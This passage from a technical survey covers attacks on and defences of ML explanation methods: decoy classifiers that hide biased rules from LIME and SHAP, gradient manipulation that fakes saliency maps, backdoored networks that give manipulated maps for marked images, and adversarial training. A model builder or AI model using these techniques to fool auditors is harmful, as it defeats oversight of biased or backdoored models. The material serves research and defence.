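The results against SHAP are weaker than they look. The model for communities disagreed with the biased rule on a quarter of real records. If the decoy rule agrees with the biased one half the time by chance, the model must have applied the decoy rule to about half of the communities. For those, attributing the output to the decoy is largely correct. SHAP was also harder to fool with two decoys, when the sensitive feature was no longer ranked first for only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities. Slack and colleagues think this is because SHAP's attributions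 must add up to the output, which spreads the credit over several features.

The attack failed when the second classifier could not distinguish artificial records from real ones. Explanation methods that query the model only on realistic inputs should therefore be harder to fool, though such inputs are difficult to generate. Researchers are still looking for a defence, and *SHLIME* (2025) is one recent attempt.

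Gradient methods have a similar weakness, even though they don't query the model on artificial inputs. For example, a company could take a border pixel that is black, with a value of zero, in nearly every MNIST image and add ten times its value to a digit classifier's score. Nearly every real digit would get the same score as before, but the gradient for that pixel would rise by 10, which could make it dominate the saliency map. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) generalises this point. If real data lie on a curved sheet in the space of possible inputs, whoever builds the model can freely choose the part of its gradient at right angles to the sheet without changing its outputs on the data.

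As a remedy, *Fairwashing Explanations* proposes keeping only the part of the gradient that runs along the sheet. That would remove the border pixel from the map, but for photographs the sheet has to be estimated.

Comparing several explanation methods can help reveal manipulation, but an attacker who expects the comparison can target several methods together. Zhang and colleagues found that images made to fool one method seldom fooled another, and Slack's models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. However, *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (2020) describes networks trained to give manipulated saliency maps for specially marked images. Some of these networks fooled three explanation methods at once and were about as accurate as those built to fool only one.

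### Smoother explanations

If sharp edges in the network make its explanations unstable, rounding them off should help. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Dombrowski's group replaced it with softplus, a smooth curve of a similar shape:

softplus(z) = log(1 + exp(βz)) / β

With β = 1, about the value the researchers recommend, the slope rises only from 0.4975 to 0.5025 as z goes from −0.01 to 0.01. They made this change only when computing the explanation, so the classifier's predictions stayed the same. The explanations of manipulated images returned to roughly what they had been before the attack. The researchers also attacked the smoothed explanations directly and found them much harder to manipulate, though not immune.

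SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, protected explanations about as well as softplus did. It typically needs 10 to 50 copies, so it takes that many times as long. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that for a network with one layer, using softplus is equivalent to averaging over infinitely many noisy copies.

Replacing ReLU only for the explanation means explaining a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues avoid this problem in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) by training the classifier itself to be smoother. They use softplus throughout, apply weight decay, and penalise large second derivatives. Their bound on how much the gradient can change between two inputs is the largest size of the second derivatives times the length of the path between the inputs. In the two-pixel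 example, the bound is 2,500 × 0.00314, or about 7.9, and the actual change was 5.

Each of the three measures made explanations more stable on CIFAR-10, and combining them worked best. The main experiments used random noise, which is a weaker test than a deliberate attack, but the bound applies to any perturbation.

Training can also help defend against these attacks. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) reports that training on inputs designed to disturb the saliency map made the maps for MNIST digits much more stable, with little effect on accuracy. Zhang's group used examples from their own joint attack to train the network that produces the maps. The maps of attacked images then looked clearly different from those of the originals.

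Smoothing can protect users from a manipulated input but not necessarily from a manipulated model. The extra gradient from the border pixel is 10 everywhere, so averaging over neighbouring inputs leaves it at 10.

### Checks that do not depend on appearance

An attacker can make a map look reasonable, so a user needs other ways to check it. One is pixel flipping, which replaces the pixels the explanation rates highest and records how the output changes. Fong and Vedaldi did something similar when they blurred the truck's bumper.

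But the edited picture is an artificial input, and a model like Slack's could detect it and behave differently. A variant avoids this problem by removing the highly rated pixels from all the training images and training a new network on the result. This shows whether those pixels contain useful information about the label, but it can't reveal a rule hidden in the original model, because it tests a different one.

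A much simpler way to check the biased classifiers is to compare their predictions across groups, which requires no explanation. The rule for defendants predicted high risk for every African American and for nobody else, and the version that fooled LIME made the same predictions on all the real records in the test. Sorting those predictions by race would have revealed the bias immediately. Real discrimination is usually less extreme and harder to separate from other differences between groups. But a model that discriminates in use still does so on real cases, and its behaviour on artificial ones doesn't change those predictions.

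### When the model itself is unstable

Ghorbani and colleagues defend the explanation methods they attacked, arguing that if the saliency maps for two similar pictures differ, the network's sensitivity to tiny changes also differs between them, and the fault is in the network. In the two-pixel example, (1, 5) and (1, 0) are both correct gradients. A method that gave the same answer at both points would be wrong about at least one of them.

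That defends the calculation well, but not the way people use it. Most people who look at a heat map want to know what the prediction depended on. The gradient of 5 holds only over a tiny distance, and y can never move the score more than 0.01 away from x. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the right explanation depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model may want to see every influence, including erratic ones. Someone who wants to understand both the model and the subject it was trained on needs an explanation that leaves out unstable influences, and that explanation may need to be more stable than the model.

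For adversarial examples, leaving out unstable influences can remove the cause of the error from the explanation. Suppose the two-pixel classifier labels a picture "gibbon" when the score is above 0.5, and a picture has x = 0.495 and y = 0. The attacker raises y by 0.00314, which raises the score to 0.505 and changes the label, so the change in y is the only cause of the error. Yet SmoothGrad, averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, gives y almost zero weight because the ripples cancel out. The plain gradient at the altered picture also gives y zero weight, because the attacker has stopped at the top of a ripple. Integrated gradients would attribute the whole change to y, but only if the baseline is the original picture.

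## Does making a network robust make its predictions easier to explain?

Smoothing an explanation hides the small fluctuations that an attack can exploit, but leaves them in the network. Adversarial training is meant to remove them. If it does, even a plain gradient might give a map that is stable and easy to read.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the loss that remains after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation for each image. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the goal as

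min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ), over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Training usually approximates the inner maximum, the attacker's problem, with a few steps of projected gradient descent. It then works on the outer minimum, the defender's problem, by adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. Each adjustment changes the network, so the attack has to start again. With a three-step attack, each update takes roughly four times as much computation as in ordinary training.

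An attack used in training may miss the true maximum, so researchers test the finished network with stronger ones. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. These are some results for L∞ perturbations:

| Data and budget | Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
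| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leaderboard's first place | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, a self-attention network | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The leading CIFAR-10 network dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. A variant called MeanSparse scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, but RobustBench lowers that to 73.1% because of attacks adapted to the variant's extra component. The ImageNet figures come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) and are based on a sample of 1,000 images.

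In the table, the leading robust network on CIFAR-10 is only about one percentage point less accurate on ordinary images than the undefended one, but it is also much larger and learned from 300 million extra generated images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust ones were less accurate on ordinary images by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published an accuracy figure for the exact one. When only exact matches were counted, the gap was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

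### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues proved that on some tasks a network can't be both highly accurate and robust, however much data it is trained on. In their example, one strong input is either +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak inputs, each mostly noise and only slightly correlated with the label.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak inputs, each averaging 0.03 in the direction of the label, with noise of standard deviation 1. The noise in their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses this average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak input by 0.06 away from the label changes the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

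No classifier can be both highly accurate on natural cases and robust to this attack. In 5% of natural cases the strong input contradicts the weak ones, and a classifier with 99% accuracy must follow the weak inputs in at least four-fifths of those cases. The attacker can make an ordinary case look identical to one of these by reversing the weak inputs. The classifier will then follow the weak inputs just as often, although they now indicate the wrong answer, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

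In this task, the robust classifier is also much easier to explain. It chooses each label from the value of one input, while the more accurate classifier adds up 10,000 tiny contributions. Photographs have no single strong input, so this example doesn't show whether adversarial training also makes image classifiers easier to explain.

### Gradients that look like the object

Tsipras and colleagues trained ordinary and robust networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet, and plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each input pixel. The gradients looked like noise for the ordinary networks but followed the edges and other visible features of the objects for the robust ones. The researchers did not process the gradients beyond scaling and clipping the values for display.

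They then attacked the networks with much larger budgets than they had used in training, such as 32 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 instead of 4. The resulting pictures still looked like noisy versions of the originals for ordinary networks, but often looked like members of another class for robust ones. Someone looking at such a picture could see why the robust network had changed its label. But a person might well change their own label too, and then the picture would no longer be an adversarial example.

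The researchers called these experiments "only exploratory". Two years later, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) still described the evidence for more human-like perception in robust networks as mostly visual.

Etmann and colleagues (2019) proposed that the further a picture is from the decision boundary, the more closely the gradient resembles the picture. This follows from the definitions for a linear classifier that gives a picture x the score w · x and changes its label where the score is zero. The distance from x to the boundary is |w · x| / ‖w‖, and dividing it by the length of x gives the absolute value of the cosine similarity between x and the gradient w.

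A picture with two pixels, (3, 4), has length 5. In a linear model, the gradient is the weights. If the weights are also (3, 4), the decision boundary is 5 away from the picture and the similarity between the picture and the weights is 1. If the weights are (4, −2), the score is 4, the boundary is only 0.89 away, and the similarity falls to 0.18. Adversarial training pushes the boundary away from the training images, so it should make the gradients look more like them. The relation is looser in deep networks because the gradient changes from one input to another. The similarity is also to the whole picture, including any background unrelated to the label.

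### Changes that natural images do not undergo

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer another explanation, which assumes that natural images lie on a curved sheet in the space of all possible images. They split the gradient into a part along the sheet and a part at right angles to it. Suppose these have lengths 3 and 4. When small random noise is added to an image, the average squared change in the output is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, so the part at right angles accounts for 16/25, or 64%, of that change. If training shortens this part from 4 to 1, its share falls to 10%. The gradient then points mostly along the sheet, towards images that could be natural, and a map of it looks more like something a person could recognise.

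Adversarial training discourages sensitivity in every direction, both along the sheet of realistic inputs and at right angles to it. A network needs some sensitivity along the sheet to tell the classes apart, but it can lose sensitivity at right angles without losing accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues therefore expected the sensitivity at right angles to disappear first.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training, using a separate network to estimate the sheet. As they made training stricter, sensitivity at right angles to the sheet fell while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. Even stricter training reduced both, and accuracy too. The gradients looked most natural at an intermediate level of robustness, so the most robust network is not necessarily the easiest to explain.

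This peak is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the distance account, in which resemblance always increases with distance. But Etmann's group compared a gradient with the picture itself, while Srinivas's group compared it with the output of an image generator. Srinivas's group used an automatic measure of similarity instead of human judges, though earlier research had found that this measure matches human perception well.

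### More faithful or only more plausible?

A gradient map shows exactly how the output responds to a very small change in the input, so in this narrow sense the noisy map of an ordinary network is as faithful as the clear map of a robust one. Adversarial training changes the network being explained but not the explanation method. Faithfulness may still improve in practice if the gradient stays informative for larger changes to the input, as results from attacks that allow large changes suggest.

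Researchers can check whether clearer maps also highlight the right things if they use pictures in which they know what is relevant. Srinivas and colleagues added a letter "A" to MNIST digits. The letter was unrelated to which digit was shown, so a good classifier should ignore it. They added noise either to the digit or to the letter. Even an ordinary network reacted less to noise on the letter than on the digit, but the difference was much larger for a robust network, whose gradients also looked natural. In this case the clear map matched what the network used. The researchers caution that many photo datasets have no such irrelevant part, because the background is often a clue to the class. A faithful gradient could then highlight the whole picture.

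A clear saliency map is weaker evidence if developers trained the network to produce it. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that saliency maps correlate positively with the edges in a picture for robust networks (0.56) and negatively for ordinary ones (−0.45). Training a network to align its gradients with edges gave it 60% of the robustness of the best adversarial training, so robustness and alignment with edges each seem to promote the other. Such a network does behave differently, but its maps would trace an object's edges because its developers trained it to do so, and a viewer could easily read more into them.

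Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks classify pictures as people do, which a user might assume if a network's map makes sense to people. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of four robust ImageNet networks disagree. For example, one network might be confident that a picture showed a lion, and the other that it showed a race car. Sixty people chose between the same two labels. Each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority choice of the other participants matched a given participant's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

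The figures near 50% show only that none of the four networks was closer to people than the others. Two networks that give opposite answers cannot both match the same person, so the average had to be about 50% however human-like the networks were.

In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were still unusually difficult for robust networks, so the gap on ordinary photographs may be smaller. But a user who sees a sensible map from a robust network cannot assume that the network would label an unfamiliar picture as a person would.

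### Counterfactual explanations and attacks

A gradient describes tiny changes, while a counterfactual explanation describes a change large enough to alter the output. To find one, a program solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = t,

where t is the output that the user asks about. A targeted attacker solves the same problem. Elliott, Law and Russell (2021), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, describe counterfactual explanations of classifiers as "simply adversarial perturbations, by a different name".

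Even so, people find "you would have got the loan with a higher income" helpful and the panda's perturbation baffling. Part of the difference comes from how distance is measured. The linear classifier with 1,000 inputs gave a picture a score of 0.5 and had weights of +0.1 or −0.1. The smallest change by L2 distance that brings the score to zero moves every input by 0.005 and has a length of 0.16. Changing as few inputs as possible to do so means moving five of them across their entire range from 0 to 1, which has an L2 length of 2.2. A person could read a list of five inputs but would also notice the change, so an attacker would prefer to move all 1,000 slightly.

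Researchers have proposed other ways to tell the two apart:

- **The true label.** Freiesleben (2021) argues that an adversarial example has to be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual need not be. An applicant with a higher income may really be a better risk, but the altered panda is still a panda. He also thinks the two differ in how close the new input has to be. An explanation is meant to give the smallest change, while an attacker can use any change that does the job.
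- **The meaning of the change.** Browne and Swift (2020) accept that the two are formally equivalent and locate the difference in what the changed features mean to people. "Income" is a concept that an applicant already has, and "pixel 40,112" is not. On their view, explaining deep networks this way requires finding out what the inner layers represent.
- **The intended use.** A bank gives the applicant a counterfactual to inform her, and an attacker uses the same calculation to deceive the bank.

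None of these differences appears in the optimisation. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular methods for finding counterfactuals and adversarial examples give the same answer, and derived limits on how much their answers can differ otherwise. A program that searches for counterfactuals may therefore return an adversarial example. If a loan model has a flaw that makes it approve anyone who reports an income ending in 7, the nearest counterfactual for a rejected applicant might be to earn £3 more. This would describe the model accurately, but it would be useless as advice on becoming creditworthy.

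### Turning an attack into an explanation

If the smallest change to a photograph that alters a network's prediction is unreadable, one can change either the network or the way one searches for the change. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) changed the network in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*. They combined adversarial training with a penalty on large gradients, then attacked the trained network, allowing large changes to the picture, and used the altered picture as the explanation. A picture altered towards "truck" is meant to show what the original lacked for the network to classify it as a truck.

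In one of their examples, a network had to classify a picture of a sandwich. Altering it towards "donut" put a hole where the bun had a wrinkle, and altering it towards "sandwich" exposed something like tomatoes and lettuce. Altering a picture of a truck towards "truck" opened a gap between the cab and the trailer, and the network's confidence rose sharply. The researchers inferred that the network had failed to recognise the truck mainly because the gap was missing. A user learns much less from Grad-CAM's maps, which were nearly the same for "cat" and "truck" when the picture showed a cat.

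The altered pictures can also expose odd rules that a network has learned. When Woods and colleagues altered that picture to increase the network's probability of "cat", the cat's body became darker and its face almost vanished. They concluded that the network had counted the face as evidence against "cat". A heat map over the face could not have shown this, but the conclusion is their interpretation of one picture.

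There are two reasons for caution. First, when the researchers altered the sandwich towards "horse", legs appeared on it and part of the background became a saddle. The method can evidently draw what the network associates with a class on almost any picture, which is closer to a global explanation than to a reason for one label. Second, the robust network is much less accurate. It classified 68.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while a network of the same design with ordinary training classified 92.2% correctly but produced altered pictures that looked like static. The clear explanations are therefore for a network that few people would choose to use, and they don't explain the more accurate network's errors.

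Robustness made ordinary attacks slightly easier to understand. Woods and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbations that would fool their robust networks. These perturbations were still very small, but they visibly accentuated some features, such as a car's door.

Elliott and colleagues left the network alone and changed the search. They begin with a standard attack, which lowers the margin M between the original class's score and the highest other score to a target T below zero. They then add a penalty for changing the network's inner layers:

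(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ · Σ ‖C_l(x′) − C_l(x)‖² + λ · ‖x′ − x‖²

Here C_l is the output of layer l. An ordinary attack makes a tiny change that grows as it passes through the layers, and the middle term penalizes such changes. The resulting perturbation is still invisible, but it is concentrated on the object instead of scattered over the picture. Blurring the size of the perturbation at each pixel produces a saliency map.

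The penalty improved the maps on several standard tests, though not always by much. One test measures plausibility by checking whether a map's highest point lies on the object. Maps from unpenalised attacks passed 83.4% of the time, and the best choice of penalty raised this to 85.1%. The penalty also helped when Elliott and colleagues removed or restored the highlighted pixels and recorded the network's response, which is closer to a test of faithfulness.

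Neither approach explains GoogLeNet's error in the original panda example. Woods and colleagues explain the predictions of a different network, and Elliott and colleagues rule out the kind of image change that made GoogLeNet classify the panda as a gibbon.

### A duality in logic

For classifiers that can be written as logical rules, the link between explanations and attacks is exact. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) define an explanation as a set of feature values that guarantees a label whatever the other features are, and that would no longer do so if any value were left out. A counterexample is the same kind of set for a different label.

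Suppose a classifier answers "panda" if a picture has eye patches and also has ears or bamboo. Its explanations and counterexamples are:

| Guarantees "panda" | Guarantees "not panda" |
|---|---|
| Eye patches and ears | No eye patches |
| Eye patches and bamboo | No ears and no bamboo |

Every entry on the left contradicts every entry on the right, because a picture that satisfied both would have two labels. Anyone who has all the ways to change a label can also work out all the reasons for it. An explanation must include eye patches to contradict "no eye patches", and ears or bamboo to contradict "no ears and no bamboo". The smallest sets that do both are exactly the two explanations. The same method recovers the counterexamples from the explanations.

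Explanations of this kind are faithful by definition. They are also useful to a defender, because they guarantee that the label won't change as long as an attacker leaves the eye patches and ears alone. But to confirm this guarantee, a program has to consider every possible setting of the other features, which quickly becomes impractical for a deep network classifying a photograph.

An explanation that guarantees the label can also be too long to read. In the classifier with 1,000 inputs, an attacker with a budget of 0.01 can lower the score by 0.001 per input, so changing any 500 inputs lowers the score from 0.5 to zero. To rule out every such attack, an explanation has to hold at least 501 inputs fixed, which is more than half of the picture. The duality holds here too, since any set of 501 inputs shares at least one input with any set of 500.
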